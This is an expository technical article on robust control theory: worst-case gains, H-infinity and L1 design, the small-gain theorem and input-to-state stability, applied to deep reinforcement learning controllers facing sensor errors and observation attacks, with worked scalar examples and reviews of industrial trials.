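# Robust Control Guarantees and Deep Reinforcement Learning under Worst-Case Sensor Disturbance

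## Feedback loops, sensor errors and what a worst-case guarantee says

A feedback controller measures a physical system, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a water pump, compares the measurement with a target and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. Engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant, sensors and controller form a closed loop, in which each affects the others. Robust control designs controllers to tolerate disturbances and differences between the plant and its mathematical model, and it proves limits on how far the loop can stray from its target. Deep reinforcement learning is a newer way to obtain a controller, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize a reward. The resulting controllers can handle plants for which conventional design fails, but they normally come with no such proven limits.

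The missing proof matters a great deal when a sensor is wrong. Thermometers drift, cables pick up interference, and an intruder on the plant's network can replace a reading with a false one. The difference between a sensor's reading and the true value is called the measurement disturbance, whatever its cause. If an adversary chooses the disturbance to harm the loop, it is called an observation attack. In either case, the wrong reading leads the controller to take a wrong action, which changes the state of the plant that the sensors measure next.

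### Learned controllers on real plants

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in the heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a testbed in Darmstadt, Germany. The plant consists of two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler, a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge, and a passive buffer tank. Each tank has temperature sensors at the bottom, middle and top. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller receives these temperatures, the heat demand, energy prices and the running state of the machines, then chooses a setting for each machine and the storage tank. The network should supply water at 70 °C while the factory is producing and at 55 °C otherwise.

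A conventional rule-based controller takes over from the learned one when the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves a permitted range, which is 45 to 85 °C in production mode. This fallback also depends on a temperature sensor. If that sensor read 3 °C too high, the water could cool to 42 °C before the rule-based controller took over.

Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller fell short of the target supply temperature by 0.9 K and the rule-based controller by 1.1 K. In a three-day trial on the real network, the learned controller fell short by 3.5 K and lost its cost advantage, while the rule-based controller's shortfall was again 1.1 K. The trial was short, and its two runs began at different temperatures. Lademann and colleagues list inaccurate and faulty sensors among the sources of uncertainty in such systems, but do not calculate how much of the gap the sensors caused.

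Larger plants already use learned control. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia, cutting amine and steam use by 10 to 15 percent. These are the company's own early figures, from an evaluation still under way. The algorithm's name (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) suggests kernel functions more than a deep neural network. The announcement mentions training in a simulator, a phased introduction and the safety functions of the existing control system, but gives no bound on the effect of a faulty sensor. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent from reinforcement learning in a production facility. That figure is second-hand, and the same paper notes that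 critics faulted Google's well-known 40 percent claim for its lack of peer review.

Many industrial AI systems stay outside the feedback loop. The chemical company Evonik Oxeno runs models at its German and Belgian sites that recommend operating conditions. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company's published method has operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. An operator can reject a strange suggestion, whereas at Fadhili the agents' output goes directly to the plant.

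### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

A controller that comes out of reinforcement learning is called a policy, and a neural policy is one that a neural network computes. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, set the problem out in the language of control. The plant has a state x, for instance a set of temperatures. At each step the policy maps the state to an action u, and the plant moves to a new state that depends on x, on u and on a disturbance w. A reward scores each step. For a pendulum that the policy must swing upright and hold there, the reward is a negative number that grows in size with the pendulum's angle from upright, its speed and the torque spent. Training looks for the network weights that maximise

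E[ r(0) + ρ·r(1) + ρ²·r(2) + … ],

where the discount factor ρ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over assumed probability distributions of starting states and disturbances.

The training program runs the policy many times in a simulator, finds the actions that led to more reward than usual, adjusts the weights slightly to make those actions more likely, and repeats. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used for both the Darmstadt controller and the pendulum experiments, limits how much each update can change the policy.

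If a sequence of sensor errors that would wreck the plant turns up only once in a billion simulated runs, it barely changes the average over those runs. If the simulator never generates the sequence, the average doesn't reflect it at all.

### The scalar example

The smallest useful closed loop has a single number as its state. Let x(t) be the deviation of some quantity from its target at step t, and let

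x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k·(x(t) + d(t)).

The controller never has x(t) itself. It has the reading x(t) + d(t), where d(t) is the measurement disturbance, and it pushes back in proportion to that reading. Take a = 1.2 and k = 0.7. Without control the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, like the temperature of a reactor that heats itself. With control, substituting the second equation into the first gives

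x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.7·d(t).

If the sensor is perfect, d is zero and the deviation halves each step: 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero.

Now suppose only that each error is at most ε in size. An error made at step t adds at most 0.7ε to the next state. One step later half of that remains, then a quarter, so the contributions of all past errors form a geometric series:

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 0.7ε·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5^(t−1)).

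The first term shrinks toward zero and the sum in brackets approaches 2 without exceeding it, so in the long run the state is at most 1.4ε from its target. A state that starts within 1.4ε of the target stays within that distance, since half of 1.4ε plus 0.7ε is 1.4ε. If a thermometer can be off by 1 °C, the temperature will be at most 1.4 °C from its target in the long run.

If the sensor always reads ε too low, the state settles at 1.4ε, so no smaller bound would hold. The reading then shows a deviation of only 0.4ε, and the controller responds with a push just large enough to hold the plant where it is.

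### The form of a guarantee

The result for the scalar loop has a logical shape that worst-case guarantees in robust control share:

*For every plant in a stated set, and for every disturbance in a stated set, the response stays below a stated bound.*

In the example, the set of plants has one member, a = 1.2, and the set of disturbances contains every sequence whose terms are at most ε in size. The long-run bound is 1.4ε. It assumes no probabilities for the errors, which may be random, constant, or timed by someone who watches the plant and knows the controller. The bound therefore covers both a worn-out sensor and an attacker, provided that neither produces an error above ε. The factor 1.4 is the closed-loop gain, the largest ratio of response size to disturbance size over all disturbances and all time.

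Covering a larger set of plants weakens the bound. If the engineer knows only that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3, the slowest-recovering plant in that range keeps 0.6 of its deviation at each step, and the bound rises to 0.7ε/0.4, or 1.75ε. If the range extends to 1.6, the bound becomes 7ε. At a = 1.7 the effect of old errors no longer decays, so a constant error makes the state drift without limit and no finite bound exists. The calculation takes more work for realistic models. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) derives upper and lower bounds on the worst gain over a family of perturbed linear systems.

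If the errors in the same loop are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the typical size of the state (its root-mean-square, the square root of the average square) is about 0.47ε, a third of the worst-case figure. The state exceeds 1.3ε in fewer than one step in 100,000. The average-case and worst-case figures are both correct, but they can lead to different conclusions. An engineer who simulated 10,000 steps with random errors would very probably see nothing above 1.3ε and might conclude that the state cannot go higher, although a fault as simple as a constant offset takes it to 1.4ε.

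Test results for neural policies are often of this kind. EXL-50U is a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a policy that held the plasma's vertical position to within 1 mm of its target in a half-second simulation. The researchers then added a 2-millisecond delay and random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 2 cm on the position readings. The policy kept the plasma within safe limits with moderate vertical oscillations, and the paper concludes that the results "confirm the policy's robustness". They confirm it for random noise, whose errors tend to cancel from one step to the next. A steady 2 cm offset, or an error that follows the plasma's motion, would need a separate test.

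Trials can sample plants as well as disturbances. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), one fixed policy ran on four simulated plants reconstructed from separate plasma shots. It tracked the commanded movement on all four, with a peak deviation of 6.2 mm on one and 36.8 mm on another. This is good evidence that the policy transfers, but the spread leaves some doubt about how well it would track on a fifth plant.

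A harder test uses optimisation to search for the most damaging sensor errors, and some methods include this search in training. Barbara and colleagues caution that policies trained this way may still fail under attacks unlike those seen in training. Any test gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, so an upper bound requires a proof.

Proofs are limited too, because they apply to a model. The Darmstadt policy's temperature shortfall nearly quadrupled between the calibrated simulation and the real pipes. A bound proved only for that simulation would have been of little use for predicting the building's behavior. To cover the building, the bound would have had to hold for a stated set of plants that included it.

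### Peak size and energy

The bound of 1.4ε measures the disturbance by its peak, the largest value that |d(t)| ever takes. Control theorists also measure disturbances by energy, the sum of d(t)² over all time. In energy form a guarantee for a loop that starts at rest reads

x(0)² + x(1)² + … ≤ γ²·(d(0)² + d(1)² + …),

and for a linear system the smallest γ that works is the H-infinity norm, a central quantity of robust control.

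Energy is a suitable measure for a temporary disturbance, such as a gust or a voltage spike, but not for a persistent sensor error. A thermometer that always reads 1 °C high adds 1 to the sum at every step, so the sum grows without limit and the inequality no longer constrains anything. In *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, Vidyasagar (1986) therefore defined the design problem as choosing the controller that minimises the largest amplitude the plant's output can reach when the source of the disturbance has bounded amplitude. He contrasted this with H-infinity theory, which assumes a source of bounded energy.

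The energy bound still has some use against persistent errors. *Input-output gains of linear periodic discrete-time systems* (Mirabbasi, Francis and Chen, 1996) notes that for linear systems whose behaviour does not change with time, the energy gain equals the gain in root-mean-square size. An error that never exceeds ε has a root-mean-square of at most ε, so the root-mean-square of the response is at most γε. But this average can hide a spike. A state that is zero for 99 of every 100 steps and 10ε on the other has a root-mean-square of exactly ε. A bound on the average may be acceptable for a heating bill, but not for a pressure vessel, which fails at the peak.

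The peak gain and the energy gain are both 1.4 in the scalar loop, but they can differ when the response has more structure. Take a system whose output is the sum of the last three errors minus the one before them. Four errors of size ε with suitable signs produce an output of 4ε, so the peak gain is 4, while the energy gain, or H-infinity norm, is about 2.66. Treating 2.66 as a limit on peaks would underestimate the worst excursion by a third. *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) shows that for a linear system with n state variables, the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm. This bound is safe but can be very loose. For the scalar loop it gives 4.2ε instead of 1.4ε, and for a model with 20 state variables the factor is 41.

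### Errors at the sensor and disturbances on the plant

Not everything that disturbs a loop comes through its sensors. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Requirements*, a set of lecture slides on control design, distinguish a load disturbance, which drives the system away from its desired state, from measurement noise, which "corrupts information about x". An opened factory door in winter is a load disturbance on the heating network, and a drifting thermometer is a measurement disturbance. With both present the scalar loop becomes

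x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.7·d(t) + w(t),

and if w never exceeds W in size, the long-run bound is 1.4ε + 2W.

The two terms look alike in the formula, but the load disturbance w acts on the plant whatever the controller does, whereas the sensor error d acts only through the controller, which multiplies it by k. A controller that ignored its sensor would be unaffected by d, but it would also lose the feedback that stabilises this plant, and every deviation would grow by a fifth per step.

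A feedback loop can detect a load disturbance from its readings in a way that it cannot detect a sensor error. The readings show the full effect of a constant push on the plant, and engineers remove that effect with integral action, a term that adds up past readings and keeps correcting until they return to zero. If the sensor always reads ε too low, integral action brings the reading to zero but leaves the true state permanently off target by ε.

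Sensor error is also harder to analyse with a neural policy. In the scalar loop, an error of size ε changes the action by at most 0.7ε, whatever the state. Barbara and colleagues put the plant disturbance w in the plant's equations but the sensor error in the network's input, so the effect of the sensor error on the action depends on how steeply the network's output changes around the current state. Their ordinary pendulum policy had sharp boundaries where the torque switched direction. Near such a boundary, a tiny error in the measured angle can reverse the motor, and the training reward had no term to prevent this.

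## H-infinity control and the small-gain theorem

The scalar loop keeps its state within 1.4 times the largest sensor error, but the example includes no reason for choosing a controller gain of 0.7. In H-infinity control, the engineer sets a limit on that factor, the closed-loop gain, and looks for a controller that stabilises the plant and keeps the gain below the limit. The small-gain theorem addresses a separate problem, which is that the real plant never quite matches its model.

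### The norm as a peak and as a worst case

Suppose the sensor error oscillates at a fixed frequency. The scalar loop is linear, so its state settles into an oscillation at the same frequency, with an amplitude that is some multiple of the error's. For x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t) − k·d(t) the multiple is

k / |e^(jω) − (a − k)|,

where ω is the frequency in radians per step and e^(jω) is the matching point on the unit circle in the complex plane. With a − k = 0.5, the nearest point of the circle is 1, which stands for an error that never changes, and the multiple there is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. An error that completes a cycle every four steps gives 0.63, and one that flips its sign at every step gives 0.47. The H-infinity norm is the peak over all frequencies:

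k / (1 − |a − k|) = 1.4.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, define the norm in this way and note that it equals the worst-case energy gain. For the scalar loop the energy version takes two lines. Write ‖x‖ for the square root of the sum of x(t)² over all time, and start the loop at rest. Each state is half the previous state minus 0.7 times the previous error, and a one-step delay doesn't alter a signal's energy, so

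‖x‖ ≤ 0.5·‖x‖ + 0.7·‖d‖, and therefore ‖x‖ ≤ 1.4·‖d‖.

A constant error can come arbitrarily close to this limit if it lasts long enough before it stops. With several sensors and states, the frequency response is a matrix, and its largest singular value (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) replaces the amplitude ratio.

The formula also gives the norm for other controller gains. At k = 0.2 the loop is on the edge of instability and the norm is infinite. As k increases, the norm falls to 1.2 at k = 1.2 and then rises again. No controller can achieve a norm below 1.2 on this plant, which is an example of the general limits on feedback.

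### Designing for a gain below γ

For a plant with one state, trying values of k is enough. For larger plants the standard method comes from Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*. They collect everything that enters from outside, including load disturbances, sensor noise and commands, into one vector w, and everything the engineer wants to keep small into another vector z. The controller sees only the measurements y and chooses the input u. In continuous time, with ẋ for the rate of change of the state, the model reads

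ẋ = A·x + B₁·w + B₂·u,  z = C₁·x + D₁₂·u,  y = C₂·x + D₂₁·w.

Given a number γ, the problem is to find the controllers that stabilise the plant and make the H-infinity norm from w to z smaller than γ.

The answer depends on two matrix equations of a type known as Riccati equations, in which a prime marks the transpose:

A′X + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁′ − B₂B₂′)X + C₁′C₁ = 0,

AY + YA′ + Y(γ⁻²C₁′C₁ − C₂′C₂)Y + B₁B₁′ = 0.

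X gives the penalty for each state when the controller can measure the full state. Y is its counterpart for estimating the state from noisy measurements. A suitable controller exists exactly when the equations for X and Y both have stabilising solutions with no negative eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue of the product XY is below γ². This last condition depends on both the quality of the sensors and the difficulty of the control task.

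A one-state plant shows how much sensor noise can matter. Let ẋ = x + u + w₁, let the sensor output be x + w₂, and let z contain x and u. The two Riccati equations are then identical, and each has a suitable solution for every γ above 1. A controller with perfect access to x could bring the gain arbitrarily close to 1. With the noisy sensor, the condition on the product of the two solutions becomes γ² − 2γ − 2 > 0, so γ must exceed 1 + √3, or about 2.73. Sensor noise therefore accounts for most of the smallest achievable worst-case gain on this plant.

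The resulting controller runs a copy of the plant model alongside the real plant, corrects the copy with each measurement, and computes u from the copy's state. The copy is simulated as if the worst possible disturbance were acting at every moment. The controller has as many states as the plant, whereas the earlier method, which Doyle and colleagues call the 1984 approach, needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. In general no direct formula gives the smallest achievable γ, so a computer tries a value, checks the conditions, and adjusts the value up or down until it is close to the limit.

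### A game against the disturbance

The same Riccati equations appear in the theory of two-player games, and Başar and Bernhard built a book-length treatment of H-infinity control on that fact. Kim and Yang (2021), in *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance*, set out the discrete-time version. One player, the controller, picks u to make the following sum small, and an opponent picks w to make it large:

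Σ (x² + u²) − λ·Σ w².

The opponent chooses the disturbance, and the total is the energy of the state and input minus λ times the energy of the disturbance. If the system starts from rest and the controller can keep this total at or below zero for every disturbance, then the combined energy of the state and input never exceeds λ times the disturbance energy. This is the H-infinity guarantee with γ² = λ.

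For the scalar plant with a = 1.2, a disturbance w that pushes on the plant, and a controller that reads x exactly, the game has the solution

P = 1 + a²P / (1 + P(1 − 1/λ)), k = aP / (1 + P(1 − 1/λ)),

provided λ is larger than P. If disturbance is infinitely expensive, the opponent stays idle and the equation reduces to that of linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimises the average cost under random disturbances. The gain is then k = 0.79. At λ = 4 the gain rises to about 1.0, and the opponent's best play is to push the state outward by about a quarter of its current deviation at each step. As λ falls towards 2.44, the gain approaches 1.2. Below 2.44 the opponent can profit without limit, so no controller meets the bound.

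Raising k from 0.79 to 1.2 cuts the worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy from 4.63 to 2.44. But under random pushes of unit variance, it raises the average cost per step by a quarter, from 1.95 to 2.44.

Kim and Yang tested a related controller on a standard model of the New England power grid with 39 nodes and ten generators. In their formulation, an opponent chooses a probability distribution for the disturbance and is penalized for moving it away from recorded samples. When the simulated disturbances came from the worst-case distribution, the generators' average frequency deviation settled in 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds under LQG control. The test favours the robust controller because it uses the kind of disturbance that the design assumed. The control effort also rose as the researchers enlarged the set of distributions. The controller reads the grid's state without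 error, and Kim and Yang leave incomplete measurements to future work.

### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem applies to two individually stable systems connected in a loop, so that each one's output feeds the other's input. A system's gain is the largest ratio of its output size to its input size. If the two gains, g₁ and g₂, satisfy g₁·g₂ < 1, the loop is stable, meaning that outside signals of finite size produce only signals of finite size inside it.

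The proof is short. Call the outside signals v₁ and v₂, and the total inputs to the two systems e₁ and e₂. Each total input is the outside signal plus the other system's output, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖v₁‖ + g₂·‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖v₂‖ + g₁·‖e₁‖.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

(1 − g₁·g₂)·‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖v₁‖ + g₂·‖v₂‖.

If g₁·g₂ < 1, dividing by the bracket gives a finite bound on e₁, and a bound on e₂ follows. The division assumes that ‖e₁‖ is finite, which is part of what needs proving, so a careful proof takes the norm of each signal only up to some time T. The same bound holds for every T, so it holds for all time.

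The small-gain argument does not require either system to be linear or time-invariant. Zames (1966) sought this generality in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looking for conditions "without, at the beginning, placing restrictions on linearity or time invariance". Marquez and Chen trace the approach, which studies systems through the sizes of their inputs and outputs, to Popov, Zames and Sandberg in the 1960s. The argument holds whether size is measured by a signal's energy or its peak. A later version by Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) suits nonlinear systems whose gain varies with the size of the signal.

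The small-gain theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, but many stable loops do not satisfy it. It does not apply to the scalar loop when the loop is split into plant and controller, because the plant alone is unstable. Engineers therefore treat the completed closed loop as one part and the model error as the other.

### How much model error the loop tolerates

Suppose the true plant has a = 1.2 + Δ, where Δ is unknown. The loop becomes

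x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) − 0.7·d(t) + p(t), with p(t) = Δ·x(t).

One system takes p to x. Its frequency response is 1/(z − 0.5), with z = e^(jω), and its H-infinity norm is 1/0.5 = 2. The other system is the model error, with gain |Δ|. The small-gain condition is 2·|Δ| < 1, so the loop is stable when |Δ| < 0.5, that is, for a between 0.7 and 1.7.

For a constant Δ, the loop is stable exactly when 0.5 + Δ lies between −1 and 1, so a can lie anywhere between −0.3 and 1.7. The small-gain theorem gives the same upper limit, but its lower limit is 0.7, which is higher than necessary by 1. The theorem uses only the size of Δ, not its sign, so it excludes a harmless error of −0.6 because an error of +0.6 would destabilise the loop.

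In return, the theorem covers far more than constant Δ. The term p(t) could be 0.4·sin(x(t)), Δ could change from step to step, or the unmodelled effect could arrive late. With a delay, most of the range the theorem gives up is not stable anyway. If p(t) = Δ·x(t−10), the loop already becomes unstable at Δ ≈ −0.53, close to the theorem's −0.5 and far from −1.5. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows more generally that, for nonlinear plants whose model errors may be nonlinear and time-varying, a modified small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

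The same inequality also bounds performance. If |Δ| ≤ δ, then ‖x‖ ≤ 2δ·‖x‖ + 1.4·‖d‖, so the gain from sensor error to state is at most 1.4/(1 − 2δ). This bound is 1.75 for δ = 0.1 and 7 for δ = 0.4, the same as for constant plants with a up to 1.3 and 1.6. Here it holds for model errors of any form with gain at most δ.

The small-gain bound can be much too cautious when several separate errors occur in known places. Suppose a plant has two uncertain parts, each with a model error of gain up to δ. The error in part 1 reaches part 2 at a hundredth of its strength, and the error in part 2 reaches part 1 at ten times its strength. A disturbance is multiplied by at most δ·0.01·δ·10 = 0.1·δ² each time it goes around the loop, so the loop is stable for δ up to about 3.2. An engineer who lumps the two errors into a single block must use the largest gain, 10, and can guarantee stability only for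 δ < 0.1. This limit is lower because the single block also allows errors that connect the strong path's output back to its own input, and the real plant has no such connection.

Control theorists have developed finer tests for such cases. The more an engineer can specify about the form of the error, the closer these tests come to the full range of error the system can tolerate. Jönsson (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, lists uncertain constants, time-varying parameters, nonlinearities and structured combinations of these as separate classes to analyse. Xu and colleagues designed the controllers in their experiments using one of the available tools, the structured singular value.

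### Bounding peaks instead of energy

A sensor's data sheet usually specifies a peak error, for instance that the reading is within 0.5 °C of the truth, and an energy bound gives a loose guarantee for errors specified this way. At the step rate of the Darmstadt heating controller, the scalar loop would take 480 steps in a day, and errors of at most ε would have a total energy of up to 480·ε². The energy guarantee alone would allow a spike of 1.4·√480·ε, about 31ε, whereas the peak bound is 1.4ε.

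The geometric series that gives the peak bound sums the absolute values of the loop's response to a single error of size 1. This sum is an L1 norm, so designing for the smallest peak gain is called L1 control. In the worst error sequence, each error has the sign that makes its contribution add to the others.

The two gains agree for this loop because its response never changes sign. They separate as soon as the sensor is slow. If each reading reaches the controller one step late, the loop becomes

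x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.7·(x(t−1) + d(t−1)),

which is still stable but rings. A constant offset of ε still produces a steady deviation of 1.4ε. A smooth oscillation with a period of about eight steps produces 3.3ε, the H-infinity norm times ε. The worst sequence of bounded errors, which holds the reading at full error one way for about four steps and then at full error the other way, produces 4.1ε. A technician who checked this loop with a constant offset would find only about a third of the deviation that a well-timed attack can cause.

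The peak view dates back to at least 1964, when *A Condition for the L∞-Stability of Feedback Systems*, a short Bell System paper, took stability to mean that every bounded input gives a bounded output. In 1986 Vidyasagar posed the design problem of minimising the peak gain directly. The L1 norm is a sum of absolute values, so linear programming can minimise it, the approach taken in the standard book by Dahleh and Diaz-Bobillo, *Control of Uncertain Systems* (1994). Energy methods have stayed popular partly because Riccati equations are convenient. The H-infinity controller needs no more states than the plant, while the best controller for peak gain can need many more.

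### What the guarantees cost

A controller designed for the worst sequence of errors usually performs worse under ordinary errors. The scalar loop shows this tradeoff for sensor errors. The random-error column gives the root-mean-square state under the same uniformly distributed errors as before.

| Controller gain k | Typical state, random errors | Largest long-run state, any errors up to ε | Model error in a that the small-gain test allows |
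|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.38ε | 2.2ε | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.47ε | 1.4ε | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.69ε | 1.2ε | 1.0 |

A gain of 0.37 is the best choice against random sensor errors alone. Raising it to 1.2 almost halves the worst-case deviation but makes the typical deviation 80 percent larger. Most of the improvement comes from the step from 0.37 to 0.7, which lowers the worst case by 0.8ε and adds 0.09ε to the typical deviation. The step from 0.7 to 1.2 lowers the worst case by only another 0.2ε and adds 0.22ε to the typical deviation. An engineer with a decent estimate of the parameter *a* would probably choose a gain near 0.7.

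In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write that the performance of H-infinity controllers under ordinary random disturbances is "often drastically reduced". They design instead for a disturbance with a random part and a worst-case part. The resulting controller is closely related to the H-infinity one, and their formulas relate the size of the trade-off to the plant's stability and controllability. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the approach to plants whose state the controller must estimate from measurements, and observes that older methods of combining average performance with robustness often give controllers that are complicated to write down and compute. Doyle showed in 1978 that a controller with the best average performance can have almost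 no tolerance for model error, so ignoring robustness is not a safe default either.

The theorems also require a nominal model of the plant, a bound on the model's error and, for the Riccati solution, linearity. Xu and colleagues tested a case in which the linear model covers only part of the task. They simulated balancing a pole on a moving cart, using controllers that received noisy or incomplete information about one point on the pole. They compared a deep reinforcement learning policy with an H-infinity controller built on a linear model that they had fitted to recorded motion. With exact measurements and the whole pole visible, the learned policy kept the pole up for the full ten seconds in every trial, and the H-infinity controller did so in 76 percent of trials. When they hid the top tenth of the pole, the learned policy still succeeded in every trial and the H-infinity controller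 in 57 percent.

The H-infinity controller tended to balance the pole perfectly from small starting angles and to fail almost immediately from larger ones. Even with exact measurements and a model fitted to the full state, it could recover from at most 7.7 degrees. The real pendulum is nonlinear, and away from upright it moves outside the set of plants that the design covered. The H-infinity controller did better than the learned policy in one setting, which used colour images with the top tenth hidden. Colour images give noisier position estimates, and there it lasted the full ten seconds in 31 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent for the learned policy. Xu and colleagues expect that a somewhat richer model, with the controller's gains adjusted as the pole tilts, could match the learned policy's range with much less data.

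## Input-to-state stability and why sensor errors are the hard case

The guarantees for linear loops are proportional: if the sensor error doubles, the worst deviation at most doubles. A nonlinear plant may respond mildly to an error of 0.1 and violently to one of 0.3, so a single gain can't describe it. In 1989 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS), which keeps the form of the guarantee but replaces the gain with a curve. A closed loop is ISS if there are functions β and γ such that

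|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(ε)

for every starting state, every ε, and every disturbance that never exceeds ε. The function β grows with the size of the starting state and shrinks to zero as time passes, so it covers the fading effect of where the loop began. The function γ starts at zero and increases, and it covers the lasting effect of the disturbance. The scalar loop's bound, |x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 1.4ε, already has this form, and its γ is a straight line.

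Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* derives the definition of input-to-state stability (ISS) from the linear bound by allowing nonlinear changes of variables. Measuring a state on a different scale should not make a stable loop unstable, but it does turn the bound's linear terms into nonlinear functions. Applying the same changes of variables to the energy inequality of H-infinity control gives a nonlinear inequality that a loop satisfies exactly when it is ISS.

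### Proving ISS and combining ISS systems

Engineers can rarely solve a nonlinear loop for x(t), so they look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that is zero at the target and grows without limit away from it. V is an ISS-Lyapunov function if its change at each step is at most −α(|x|) + σ(|d|), where α and σ are increasing functions that start at zero and α grows without limit. In the scalar loop V = |x| works, because

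|x(t+1)| − |x(t)| ≤ −0.5·|x(t)| + 0.7·|d(t)|.

The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| exceeds 1.4·|d|, which gives the long-run bound of 1.4ε without summing a geometric series. In continuous time, where the condition applies to the rate of change of V, Sontag and Wang proved that a loop is ISS if and only if such a function exists.

If one ISS system feeds another, the pair is also ISS. If each feeds the other, the nonlinear small-gain theorem of Jiang, Teel and Praly applies. The linear theorem multiplies two constant gains, while the nonlinear one composes two gain functions, γ₁ and γ₂. Roughly, if γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, and the combined system is ISS. For example, if γ₁(s) = √s and γ₂(s) = s²/2, neither function is bounded by a constant multiple of s, because √s/s grows without limit as s approaches zero and (s²/2)/s does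 so as s increases. But γ₁(γ₂(s)) is about 0.71s, so the loop satisfies the condition.

The theorem also applies to sensor errors that grow with the state. Suppose the sensor in the scalar loop misstates the deviation by up to a fraction p of its size. The gain from sensor error to state is 1.4, so the condition is 1.4p < 1, which allows p up to 0.71. This limit is exact for a sensor that reads too low. If the sensor shows only 29 percent of the deviation, the controller corrects a fifth of the true deviation per step, which only just offsets the plant's own growth.

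### Linear and nonlinear plants

Any linear controller that stabilises a linear plant when the sensor is perfect also makes the loop ISS when the sensor has errors. The scalar argument carries over to a closed loop x(t+1) = M·x(t) − N·d(t), where M and N are matrices and d(t) is the sensor error. Because the loop is stable, the powers of M shrink to zero geometrically, so past errors no larger than ε add at most ε·(‖N‖ + ‖MN‖ + ‖M²N‖ + …) to the state, which is finite. This bound may be large, but it exists for errors of any size.

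Now change the plant to x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t). With an exact reading y, the controller u = −y² + 0.5y cancels the square, and the state halves at each step as before. With y = x + d, the cancellation is imperfect:

x(t+1) = (0.5 − 2d(t))·x(t) + 0.5d(t) − d(t)².

The sensor error now multiplies the state. If errors stay within 0.2, the multiplier is at most 0.9 and the state remains bounded. A constant error of −0.3 makes the multiplier 1.1, and from most starting points the deviation grows by about 10% per step without limit. An actuator error of the same size would do little harm. If the plant received u + w instead of u, w would act like the load disturbance in the scalar loop, and the state would eventually stay within twice the largest |w|, however large that was.

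A better formula for u would not remove the problem. The states x and x + 2ε can produce the same reading, so the controller applies the same u to both, and the next states are 4ε(x + ε) apart. At least one of them is therefore 2ε(x + ε) or more from the target. When ε = 1 and x is positive, that state is at least 2x + 2 from the target, farther than either starting state.

### Redesigning for actuator errors

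In continuous time, actuator errors can also wreck a nonlinear loop, but engineers have a general remedy. Sontag gives the plant ẋ = x + (x² + 1)·u as an example. The obvious controller, u = −2x/(x² + 1), leaves ẋ = −x, and every deviation dies away. With an actuator error w the loop becomes

ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)·w.

A constant error of 1 drives the state from zero to infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even an error that fades to zero can do damage: starting from √2, the error 1/√(2t + 2) makes the state grow as √(2t + 2). If the engineer adds −x to the controller, the loop becomes

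ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)·w,

and the cubic term dominates far from the target. The constant error of 1 now leaves the state at about 0.57.

Sontag's 1989 work showed that a redesign of this kind works for any plant with a smooth stabilising feedback. Let V be a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed loop, and let b(x) be the amount that one unit of control adds to the rate of change of V. An actuator error w adds b(x)·w to that rate, and subtracting b(x) from the control law adds −b(x)². The sum −b(x)² + b(x)·w is at most w²/4, however large b(x) is, so the disturbance adds only a bounded amount to the rate, as the ISS-Lyapunov condition requires.

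The argument fails for sensor errors because the controller has to compute b from the reading, so the added term becomes −b(x + d)·b(x). If the error flips the sign of b, the correction raises V instead of lowering it. In the example with one state variable, this can happen only close to the target, because a reading has the wrong sign only when the error is larger than the deviation. With two state variables, it can happen at any distance.

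### Freeman's counterexample

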